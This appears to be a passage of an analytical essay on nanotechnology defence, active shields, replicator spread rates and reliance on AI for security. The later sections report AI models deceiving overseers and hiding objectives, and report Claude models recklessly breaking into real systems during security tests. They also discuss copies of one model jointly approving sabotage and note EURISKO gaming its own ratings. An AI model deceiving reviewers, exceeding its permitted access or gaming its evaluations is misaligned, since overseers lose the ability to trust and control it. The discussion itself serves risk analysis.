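Most of what people now call nanotechnology is far more modest than the atomically precise manufacturing that Drexler has in mind. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that investigated the subject, distinguishes such manufacturing from existing products and techniques, such as carbon nanotubes and DNA folded into chosen shapes, neither of which copies itself.

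### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping discover a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine placing single atoms would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about this.

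Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need them. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and the molecule's own bonds would keep its atoms together.

Smalley took up that comparison, arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and that no living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. He said that if Drexler's machine contained water, it could make little beyond the materials of biology, and that without water it would need chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler then described a desktop factory with no enzymes, in which conveyors would carry molecules to devices that pressed them together. He said that holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction,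 and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

Smalley's argument about fingers did not apply to Drexler's designs, which had none. His point about the short list is much stronger, because only experiments can show how many reactions would work. Drexler had supported his case with calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book, but nobody had built the machines. He later told Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*.

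In 1986 the best programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and Drexler suggested designing artificial proteins that folded more predictably. AI has since largely removed this obstacle. It now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well and designs new ones, including antibodies. Chemists have also made simple molecular motors, and physicists have been moving individual atoms with microscope tips since 1989.

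These advances follow the route Drexler outlined, but as of 2026 no laboratory has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone a self-replicating one. AI-designed proteins also work mostly in water, so Smalley's objection still applies.

### Designing ahead

Engineers who understand the physics can design a machine before anyone has the tools to make it. Drexler called this design-ahead. He expected automated engineering, meaning AI that generates and tests designs, to produce many such designs before the first assembler worked. Change would then come suddenly for both attackers and defenders. With fast replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

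This is why he thought the defenders would need AI. It would have to be good at engineering, but it would not need to hold a conversation. His main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that used rules of thumb and invented new ones. In 1981 Lenat gave it 200 pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game. Every night the program designed fleets and tested them in simulated battles, and every morning Lenat discarded the poor ones. The resulting fleet looked odd, but it won the national championship. Lenat and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave EURISKO about 40% of the credit.

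Drexler then estimated how fast a much better system might work, given that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. He imagined a block of circuits the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts of power, that would do a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. In a year, such machines could do a million years' worth of engineering for the defenders.

An AI that could do a million years' worth of thinking in a short time could not do a million years' worth of experiments in that time. Tests on very small machines could be quick because the machines move quickly, but learning how a defensive system affected a forest would take several seasons. No computer could check every possible threat individually, either. A small protein of 100 amino acids, chosen from the usual 20 kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences. Designers would instead have to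 look for features that all dangerous replicators share, such as the heat they give off.

EURISKO also illustrates how a design system can go wrong. One of the rules it generated reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as co-discoverer of every valuable idea, and Lenat had to add rules to remove others like it. In a simulated contest between shields and replicators, a design could similarly win by exploiting a mistake in the simulator, and engineers would find out only by testing a physical version.

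### Sealed laboratories and public argument

For those tests, Drexler proposed a laboratory inside a sphere, with a working space no wider than a human hair, which would still hold millions of assemblers. A layer of sensors would surround the space, followed by a shell, an explosive charge, more sensors and an outer wall of diamond. If anything broke through in either direction, the sensors would set off the charge, destroying everything inside, and the diamond would contain the blast.

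Only information could leave these laboratories. Inside, researchers, hobbyists and even children could build whatever they liked, including voracious replicators. If a public review found a design safe, people could make it outside with "limited assemblers", programmed to produce only approved things.

A file describing a deadly replicator could leave the laboratory as easily as one describing a medicine, and anyone with an unrestricted assembler could then build the replicator. The sphere therefore protects against accidents, but protection against malice depends on controlling the assemblers outside it. Drexler accepted that this control could not last forever. The leading group might delay others by destroying the records of how it made its first assemblers, but he thought somebody would eventually build one independently.

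Drexler said less about how to control the AI that produced the designs. He suggested that AI systems could restrain one another, as courts and other institutions can. He also wanted people to judge the results in a "fact forum", an idea from the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz. Each side in a technical dispute would list its main facts and question the other side in front of a referee. A panel of competent outsiders, approved by both sides, would then write down what was known and what was uncertain, without recommending a policy. A forum could consider, for example, whether an active shield was safe or whether people could trust a particular AI system.

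A panel could not read everything that Drexler's imagined machine produced, since an hour's output would represent about 360 years of an engineer's work. But the panel could examine the test results and ask a rival team to attack the design, which would be a much better check than relying on the AI's own assessment.

### The active shield

An active shield would be a standing defence made of nanomachines that find and disable hostile ones, somewhat as white blood cells deal with germs. Drexler wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems to develop it by competing in sealed laboratories, with some inventing replicators and others inventing defences. The best shields would go on to larger tests in Earthlike environments in space before people installed one on Earth.

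Drexler gave several reasons to think a shield could win. Living things have defended themselves against molecular replicators for a billion years. Defenders also know their own ground and can stockpile machines in advance. And the shield would face only what people could assemble in secret, rather than a rival power's whole industry, because he expected the leading group of countries to use its temporary lead to stop opponents from catching up.

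The comparison with biology shows that this sort of defence can work, but is poor evidence that it would be reliable enough. Immune systems often fail, and a species survives if some of its members do, but there is only one biosphere. The last reason is a frightening political assumption, because a rival that expected the leader to suppress it permanently might attack first.

Drexler preferred a shield to a ban because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, which gives a treaty no obvious place to draw the line, and because inspectors could not find microscopic weapons. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, and Ralph Merkle also argued against a ban in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), saying that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might develop defences.

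### How fast a replicator could spread

The most detailed estimates of what a shield would face come from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas estimated that the simplest free-living replicator would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with at least 15 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed it down, one such machine could turn the carbon in all living things into copies of itself in about two hours.

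Replicators released in one place and carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Using a figure of Drexler's, Freitas assumed that making each kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, which gives a minimum time for the last doubling:

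time = heat released / (heat radiated at the highest allowed temperature − heat absorbed from the Sun)

If the replicators copied themselves slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all living matter. If they worked fast enough to heat the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days. With a limit of 27°C, heat would start to slow them when they had consumed only 0.001% of living matter, and the rest would take about seven months. Freitas therefore recommended that satellites watch the whole Earth continuously for unexplained warm spots.

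These times depend heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought a highly efficient process might release a thousandth as much heat, which would shorten the last doubling at boiling point to about 17 minutes. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

A mailing list reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that heat sensors might not detect replicators scattered widely before they began to multiply. Peter McCluskey's more serious objection was that an attacker only has to kill living things, which takes less energy than converting them into machines. He thought destruction could spread about ten times faster than the heat calculation suggests.

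Freitas had considered attacks of this type, in which replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. Defenders would have the advantage while the replicators were multiplying, because their machines would not have to reproduce and could be devoted to fighting, and because breaking a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction began, defenders could fully rely only on what they had already prepared.

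### Whether a shield could act in time

The case that demands the fastest response in Freitas's analysis is a dust of replicators that float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide and water vapour. If they began evenly spread, they would block 1% of sunlight after about 44 hours and nearly all of it three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final number. At the same growth rate, that would give about 14 hours' warning (2,750 seconds × ln 10^8).

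Freitas proposed a net of fibres one nanometre thick, carried by tiny flying machines that could not copy themselves. Each of a million sites would launch 88 kilograms of these machines. The net would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, longer than the 14 hours of warning. However, brief darkness would not kill most living things, and the dust would stop multiplying exponentially once its particles were shading one another. Freitas thought filters could clean the air in about 15 minutes, but they would require 10,000 times as much mesh. Either way, the defenders would have to build and deploy the defensive machines years before anyone knew whether they were needed.

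### Unknown designs and false alarms

A shield would also have to distinguish hostile machines from everything else. The air is full of spores, bacteria and soot, and Freitas's net would need special procedures for birds and insects that had breathed in replicators. A list of known threats would not detect a new design, just as DNA screening software missed proteins that AI had altered.

The shield could instead attack every machine that lacked an approved identification signal. That would deal with unknown designs, but an attacker could try to copy the signal, and the shield would destroy an honest company's products if their signal was faulty. The signal would not help the shield identify an altered microbe, because natural microbes have no signal either. Freitas listed telling friend from foe as a subject for research.

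A shield could produce far more false alarms than any missile-warning centre. Freitas imagined protecting one person with about 100 billion monitoring machines, which would inspect each of the body's roughly 100 trillion cells once a day. If the machines wrongly identified an attacker once in every trillion checks (a rate chosen only for illustration), that person would have 100 false alarms a day. A second check by a different kind of sensor would remove most of them if the two sensors erred independently. Without a second check, the shield might repeatedly attack healthy tissue.

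Freitas calculated that a milligram of hostile machines would need about 60 years to kill someone by drilling through tissue, which would leave plenty of time for second checks. But the same milligram could kill much faster if it carried a strong poison.

### A weapon and an instrument of surveillance

Freitas extended this monitoring to all plants and animals. Visiting each of their cells about once a year would take 10^21 machines. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power, but they would be inside every person and crop. Drexler had rejected worldwide policing of research by any ordinary government as "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". A shield could be less intrusive than police if its machines could report only replicators, but citizens would need a way to verify that limit.

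Whoever controlled the shield's list of targets could use the shield as a weapon. A government could add a rival's medical machines to the list, or an intruder could send out a false update. If every defensive machine ran the same software, one bad update could disable or misdirect all of them worldwide. Formal verification could help ensure that the machines accepted only properly signed updates, but it could not prevent an authorised signer from approving a malicious one.

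Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that a shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. Defensive machines that cannot copy themselves, which Freitas preferred, would limit this danger because a faulty batch would wear out instead of spreading.

Even a harmless shield could look threatening to countries that did not control it. In a paper published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Mark Gubrud argued that assemblers could shift the balance of power so abruptly that countries would rearm and go to war. Arms control might prevent this, but only with unprecedented cooperation. Drexler had considered having the democracies and the Soviet bloc develop the technology together. He pointed out that verifying a ban would also require very close cooperation, with each side's experts constantly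 in the other's laboratories. Joint development would also be the best way to convince both sides that a shield was purely defensive.

### Factories that cannot run loose

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that useful nanotechnology required free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix argued this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised the paper's argument that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things with molecular precision. He complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition.

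The alternative was a nanofactory, a fixed machine that would receive prepared chemicals, power and instructions from outside. One factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow exponentially, but a factory without its supplies would stop. A free-living replicator would also have to move around, digest whatever materials it found, and carry its own plans, and nobody would include all those abilities by mistake. Freitas had likewise thought it highly unlikely that such machines would arise solely by accident.

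Someone could still build a dangerous self-replicating machine on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one. Freitas had already called for a moratorium on building free-roaming artificial replicators in hardware, but not on simulating them. These bans are much narrower than the ban on all nanotechnology that Drexler opposed, and industry would lose little by accepting them.

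Phoenix and Drexler considered ordinary weapons a greater danger than replicators, because they would be easier to build and more attractive to governments. A country with nanofactories might produce missiles or drones in enormous numbers. Even a perfect shield against microscopic replicators would not stop these weapons.

### Drexler's later view of AI and security

Drexler returned to the problem of untrusted AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that very capable AI could consist of many separate systems doing limited tasks, rather than a single agent with plans of its own. One system could propose a design and others could look for flaws, while people decided what to build. He thought it would be fairly easy to keep such systems from conspiring by giving them different training, information and goals. A world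 that had used advanced AI to prepare its defences could remain secure even if somebody later built a hostile system.

This answer is clearer than the one Drexler gave in 1986, and it does not depend on nanotechnology. But AI reviewers that share the same mistakes could all approve the same faulty shield without conspiring. Engineers could measure this risk before relying on the reviewers by hiding known faults in a set of designs and counting how many every reviewer misses.

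## Arguments for and against relying on AI

People have given very different jobs to AI, or the simpler automation that came before it, from NORAD's computers to Drexler's shields. The table compares how easily people could find each system's mistakes and how much harm a false alarm would do.

| Case | Job of AI or earlier automation | Can people check its output before acting? | Are there realistic tests? | Cost of a false alarm | Does an adversary adapt? |
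|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979–80 | Component | Within minutes, against the sensors | Only for small launches | Bombers on alert; at worst, war | Yes |
| Soviet warning systems | Component; adviser (RYaN) | Alarms within minutes; RYaN's forecasts hardly at all | Only for small launches | At worst, war | Yes |
| Missile defence (SDI) | Component | The program in part; its choices in battle, no | Not for a mass attack | Wasted shots | Yes, even during the battle |
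| Verified software | Designer | Yes, against a specification | Yes, for many attacks | An unnecessary repair | Yes, by attacking what the proof leaves out |
| Nuclear command today | Mostly component, largely planned | Designs yes; live warnings within minutes | Only for small launches and maintenance | From a wasted repair to war | Yes |
| Language models in a crisis | Adviser | Facts yes, if there is time; forecasts no | Only simulated crises | A clash with a nuclear power | Yes |
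| DNA screening | Component | Yes, by holding the order | Mostly, with harmless substitutes | Staff time and delayed research | Yes |
| Outbreaks and vaccines | Component; designer | Yes, in laboratories and trials | Yes, except for unknown pathogens | A follow-up test | Only if someone made the pathogen |
| Active shields | Designer, then component | Designs only, in sealed laboratories | None yet | Damage to healthy tissue or wildlife | Yes |

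An adversary can adapt in every case except a natural outbreak, and nobody can rehearse the worst events, such as a mass missile attack or an engineered pandemic. The cases differ most in how much time people have and how much harm a mistake would do. DNA suppliers and engineers who check proofs can use a tool that is often wrong, but officers responding to a missile warning cannot.

### The argument for building superintelligence first

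Most of these jobs are limited in scope. A more ambitious proposal is to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, before other dangerous technologies arrive, so that it can help defend against them.

In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published as a book chapter in 2008, the American AI theorist Yudkowsky (2006) argued that safe AI should come before nanotechnology. He thought AI with suitable aims would help people a great deal in dealing with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would mainly supply faster computers, which would make it easier to build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it safe.

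The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). If nanotechnology comes first, people face its dangers and later those of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect them from nanotechnology. Bostrom noted that this could be a reason to develop superintelligence sooner even if it were the riskiest technology, because people would have to face that risk in either order.

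Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* compares powerful technologies other than AI to guns for children lost among wolves and bears, and well-built AI to an adult who could look after them. The main worry about relying on AI is that people might be unable to overrule it, just as the children could not overrule the adult.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some situation, so it adds up the longer people stay in it. One example is the danger of nuclear war while rival countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Hurrying does not necessarily reduce a step risk, and Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

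As an invented example, suppose nanotechnology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until superintelligence arrives to defend against it, and creating superintelligence carries a one-off risk of 10%. The chance of surviving both is about 74% if nanotechnology arrives 20 years before superintelligence (0.99^20 × 0.9), compared with 90% if superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology.

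The result changes if waiting makes superintelligence safer. Suppose that creating it today would carry a 30% risk, and that 20 years of research would cut this to 10%. Building superintelligence first would give a 70% chance of survival, slightly worse than the 74% from building nanotechnology first. Delaying both for 20 years would raise the chance to 90%, if other dangers in the meantime were negligible.

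Bostrom made this objection himself. In 2014 he thought there were strong reasons to expect the step risk to fall over several decades, partly because research on controlling AI had only just begun. He also believed state risks were low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger.

The best time to stop waiting depends on how fast each risk changes. If h is the yearly background risk and p(t) is the step risk after t years, then:

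chance of survival = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

If the background risk is h a year and research cuts the step risk by a fixed proportion g each year, survival is most likely when people wait until the step risk has fallen to h/(h + g). For example, if h is 0.2% and g is 5%, they should wait until the step risk is about 3.8%. Starting from 10%, that would take 19 years and raise the chance of survival from 90% to 92.5%. If the background risk were 1% a year instead, they should go ahead at once. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits the general rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

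*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes, without the formula, that delaying AI tends to lower the total risk if AI's risk is high compared with all the others combined, and otherwise tends to raise it. Nobody knows these risks well enough to say which is true. Even estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war, which specialists have studied for decades, are extremely uncertain.

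### What the argument takes for granted

A successful superintelligence might prevent many accidents, but preventing deliberate wars is a political task. Here Bostrom relied on scenarios in which superintelligence leads to a single worldwide authority that can stop countries from fighting. Many governments would consider such an authority a danger, and some might go to war to prevent it. If superintelligence only advised existing governments, they could ignore it and the state risk from nuclear weapons would continue. Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, also warn that AI will not solve the most important problems first, or cancel out the new risks it creates, unless people steer it to do so.

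AI speeds up the development of the other technologies, which the argument treats as separate from it. AI can already redesign proteins in ways that DNA screening software may miss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. A superintelligence developed before nanotechnology might therefore make nanotechnology possible within a few years, before anyone had built defences. Its owners and the owners of every rival system would have to keep some designs secret.

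Present risks may also be higher than Bostrom supposed. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his book, bases this objection on the Great Filter, the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. A hostile superintelligence would probably spread through space too, and astronomers have seen no sign of one. Civilisations may therefore be destroyed before they can build superintelligence, which would be a reason to develop it sooner. But the lack of visible civilisations could equally mean that life or intelligence hardly ever arises, in which case it is not evidence of present danger.

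A government that accepted the argument might try to beat its rivals to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that racing developers would sacrifice safety for speed, which would raise the step risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field.) A country that expected to lose the race might also start a war to stop the winner.

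Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems. If so, slowing all AI development would also slow safety research. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom now favours developing AI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could study the system they were about to release, but a rival could get ahead by not pausing. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

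His 2026 paper accepts far higher risks because it counts only people who are alive now. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years to live. Superintelligence would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of AI killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure comes from an assumed cure for ageing, not from better protection against weapons.

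*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. The leaders who decide might therefore take a risk that is too high for everyone else.

### When checking is easier than designing

A more practical argument for using AI is that people can often check a design they could not have produced. For example, finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to get a 600-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply a proposed pair to check it.

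AI could make research so cheap that it is worth trying methods with only a tiny chance of success. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a hypothetical team of half a dozen mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. At best, the team might produce one promising idea a year for about $1 million. The paper estimates that AI could generate and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. However, attackers get the same advantage, and they need only one method that works.

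Trying a huge number of designs is safe only if the test used to screen them is very accurate. Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 designs for a safeguard, of which ten are good. The test passes all the good designs, but also one in 1,000 of the bad ones. About 100 bad designs will pass, so by Bayes' rule a design that has passed has only about a 9% chance of being good (10 in 110). If human engineers submitted ten designs to the same test and half were good, a design that passed would almost certainly be good.

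The odds are worse if the AI system learns from its test results, because it may get better at exploiting the test's mistakes, as EURISKO's rule did when it took credit for other rules' ideas. Engineers can guard against this by holding back a second, different test and using it rarely. In the example, a second test that was equally accurate and made independent errors would pass the ten good designs and, on average, only 0.1 bad ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a similar limit on reviewing an AI's plans, under which the reviewer could reject only a few before the project ended.

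The case for relying on AI is strongest when a proof checker can verify its work, because proof checkers almost never accept a false proof. A laboratory can quickly check whether a nanobody binds to a virus, but needs much longer to find out whether it is safe for people. Engineers could have checked a design for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) only against the attacks they had imagined. A crisis adviser's forecast is harder still to check, because the leader has to act before knowing whether it was right.

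An engineer can confirm that a design contains a particular safeguard by finding it, but must examine everything to confirm that the design contains nothing harmful. Inspecting only the source code of Ken Thompson's altered compiler, for example, would not reveal the alteration.

### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Even perfectly checked defences will not help if AI improves attacks faster. Yudkowsky thought that defending usually takes more advanced technology than attacking, and pointed out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in several kinds of conflict, including computer hacking, extra investment by both sides may favour attackers at first and defenders later.

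A simple model of software flaws illustrates this. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them, independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

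If AI raised each side's chance of finding any given flaw from 10% to 50%, the defender would be much worse off, but if it raised both chances to 99%, the defender would be much better off. Even at 99%, in a system with 100 flaws, the attacker would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed (1 − 0.9901^100). At 99.9%, the chance would be about 10%. The defender also has to install every repair without breaking anything, which American agencies and companies apparently struggled to do in November 2026.

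The model works for software because a program has a limited number of flaws and its owner can repair them. A pathogen can change in far more ways, and nobody can repair the human body in the same way. A building's owner, however, can keep adding air filters until very little virus remains in the air.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence. His examples included secure software, better air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines. He preferred defences that people could use without giving much power to a central authority. His proposal resembles Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which also calls for slowing down dangerous technologies.

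Some researchers object that if a technology is possible, somebody will develop it whatever anyone does. Bostrom replied that it still matters when the technology arrives and who has it first. A more serious difficulty is that many tools, such as AI systems that find software flaws, can help attackers as well as defenders. An air filter is almost useless as a weapon, so filters are a safer choice for this kind of programme. In 2025 Buterin accepted that defensive technology might not be ready in time. He suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

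Defenders also lose time because governments buy equipment slowly. Generous and colleagues point out that construction of the first *Columbia*-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. AI that designs a countermeasure in a week will save little time if the navy needs a decade to install it. An attacker who needs only software or a small laboratory can move much faster.

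### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. To illustrate, he asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home with simple materials. The hypothesis, which Bostrom did not claim was true, is that continued progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that civilisation will then very probably be devastated unless it gets much better at policing individuals and at governing the world.

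AI could make the policing possible by monitoring everyone, which no state could afford to do with human officers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises this remedy and quotes Bostrom's condition that not "even a single state" may fail to put its citizens under continuous surveillance. A government could use that surveillance to crush its opponents, which would be another kind of disaster. False alarms would also be very common. If software monitoring eight billion people wrongly accused one in a million each day, police would receive 8,000 false accusations daily.

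Controlling scarce materials and services is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone. Someone who wants to build a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and someone who wants to make a designed protein usually needs to order DNA. Governments can monitor who obtains these. This will work only while people need such materials and services, and AI may help them find ways to do without them.

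### A model of hidden nuclear programmes

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a contest between countries that hide nuclear weapons programmes and the inspectors who look for them. Each side's technology has a score. Concealment starts at 20 and grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, at a speed that depends on AI. Detection starts at 50 and rises in jumps, because inspectors have usually gained new tools only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the model, the chance of catching a programme falls as concealment improves, but never drops below 10%. Once concealment is far ahead, countries attempt secret programmes up to four times as often.

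The table gives the chance that at least one programme escapes detection within ten years. In the last column, detection gets three large upgrades instead of two modest ones, with the first after a year.

| Concealment technology doubles every | Modest upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection works very well if AI progress is moderate, but not if it is extremely fast. With extremely fast progress, Allison and Herzog expect more benefit from controlling the technology itself or reducing countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

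The percentages are illustrations, because the scores don't correspond to anything observable. The result for very fast progress also follows largely from the assumptions. Detection never exceeds 82 points even with the large upgrades, while concealment can approach 120, so concealment must exceed detection if it grows quickly enough. The outcome might be different if inspectors could adopt AI as fast as the countries they inspect.

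One of the paper's checks also appears to contain an error. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula, that number is proportional to one minus the minimum chance, which falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, so the number should fall by about 6%.

AI might also threaten countries' existing nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find missile submarines and mobile launchers, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countries could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon may be right, but a government that believed its missiles would soon be useless might still fire them early in a crisis.

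### One model as designer, tester and reviewer

Defenders also need to know how far they can trust the AI that designs their defences. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of its designs, and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of these mistakes. After review, only 0.5% of the designs would be dangerous. But if the reviewer is a copy of the same model, and half the mistakes come from something the model misunderstands, the copy will miss all of that half, as well as one in ten of the rest. About 2.75% of the designs would then be dangerous, and adding ten more copies would reduce this only to about 2.5%. Using a reviewer from another company may not help enough, because different companies' models share many of their mistakes.

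If engineers in different countries use the same popular model to design safeguards, a single misunderstanding by the model could weaken all of them. Human engineers also share mistakes, as the designers of the Thule radar did when they failed to account for echoes from the Moon, but differences in training and experience make it less likely that engineers everywhere will make the same one. Designers can reduce the danger by seeking evidence that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as a physical test, a machine-checked proof, or a review by people who gain from finding faults.

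### Losing the people who could check

People may also lose the ability to notice a model's mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers leave people the tasks a machine cannot do, while the machine takes away the practice they need to stay good at those tasks.

There is some evidence from medicine that relying on AI can weaken experts' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. When experienced doctors then worked without it, they found precancerous growths in about 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a change in the patients, may explain part of the fall.

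Attacks are so rare that officers at a warning centre never get to practise on a real one, which makes the problem worse. But AI could also help to maintain their skills by generating realistic exercises. Officers could regularly assess simulated alarms from the raw sensor data with the AI switched off, and their commanders could measure whether they were getting worse. These exercises should run on separate computers, because in November 1979 simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live warning displays as if it were real.

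### A designer with other aims

An AI system with aims that its developers did not intend might put a fault where reviewers were unlikely to look. Generous and colleagues cite research in which large models deceived their human overseers and hid their objectives. They warn that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter, because it would not share the motives that make threats work on people.

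Recent incidents point to recklessness as a less dramatic danger. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

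The incidents are therefore evidence of recklessness in carrying out a task, not of a secret plan. Recklessness would still be dangerous in an AI that designs or runs a safeguard, and a model advising on a nuclear crisis could make the same mistake about what was real. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its criticism of the models is more convincing than its finding that they hid nothing, which outsiders should check.

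One reply is that militaries already rely on people who might be spies or saboteurs. They limit what each person can do, and for nuclear weapons they require two people to act together. Engineers could similarly give an AI designer no access to working systems, accept its software only with a proof, and divide the work among several AI systems, as Drexler proposed. Many useful jobs, such as simulating a fault in each part of a warning network, need only a narrow program with no general ability to make plans.

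These precautions would reduce the danger considerably, but the comparison with people fails when several of the AI systems are copies of one model. The two-person rule works because two officers are unlikely to be traitors with the same plan. Two copies of a model might have the same unintended aim and could approve the same sabotage without communicating.
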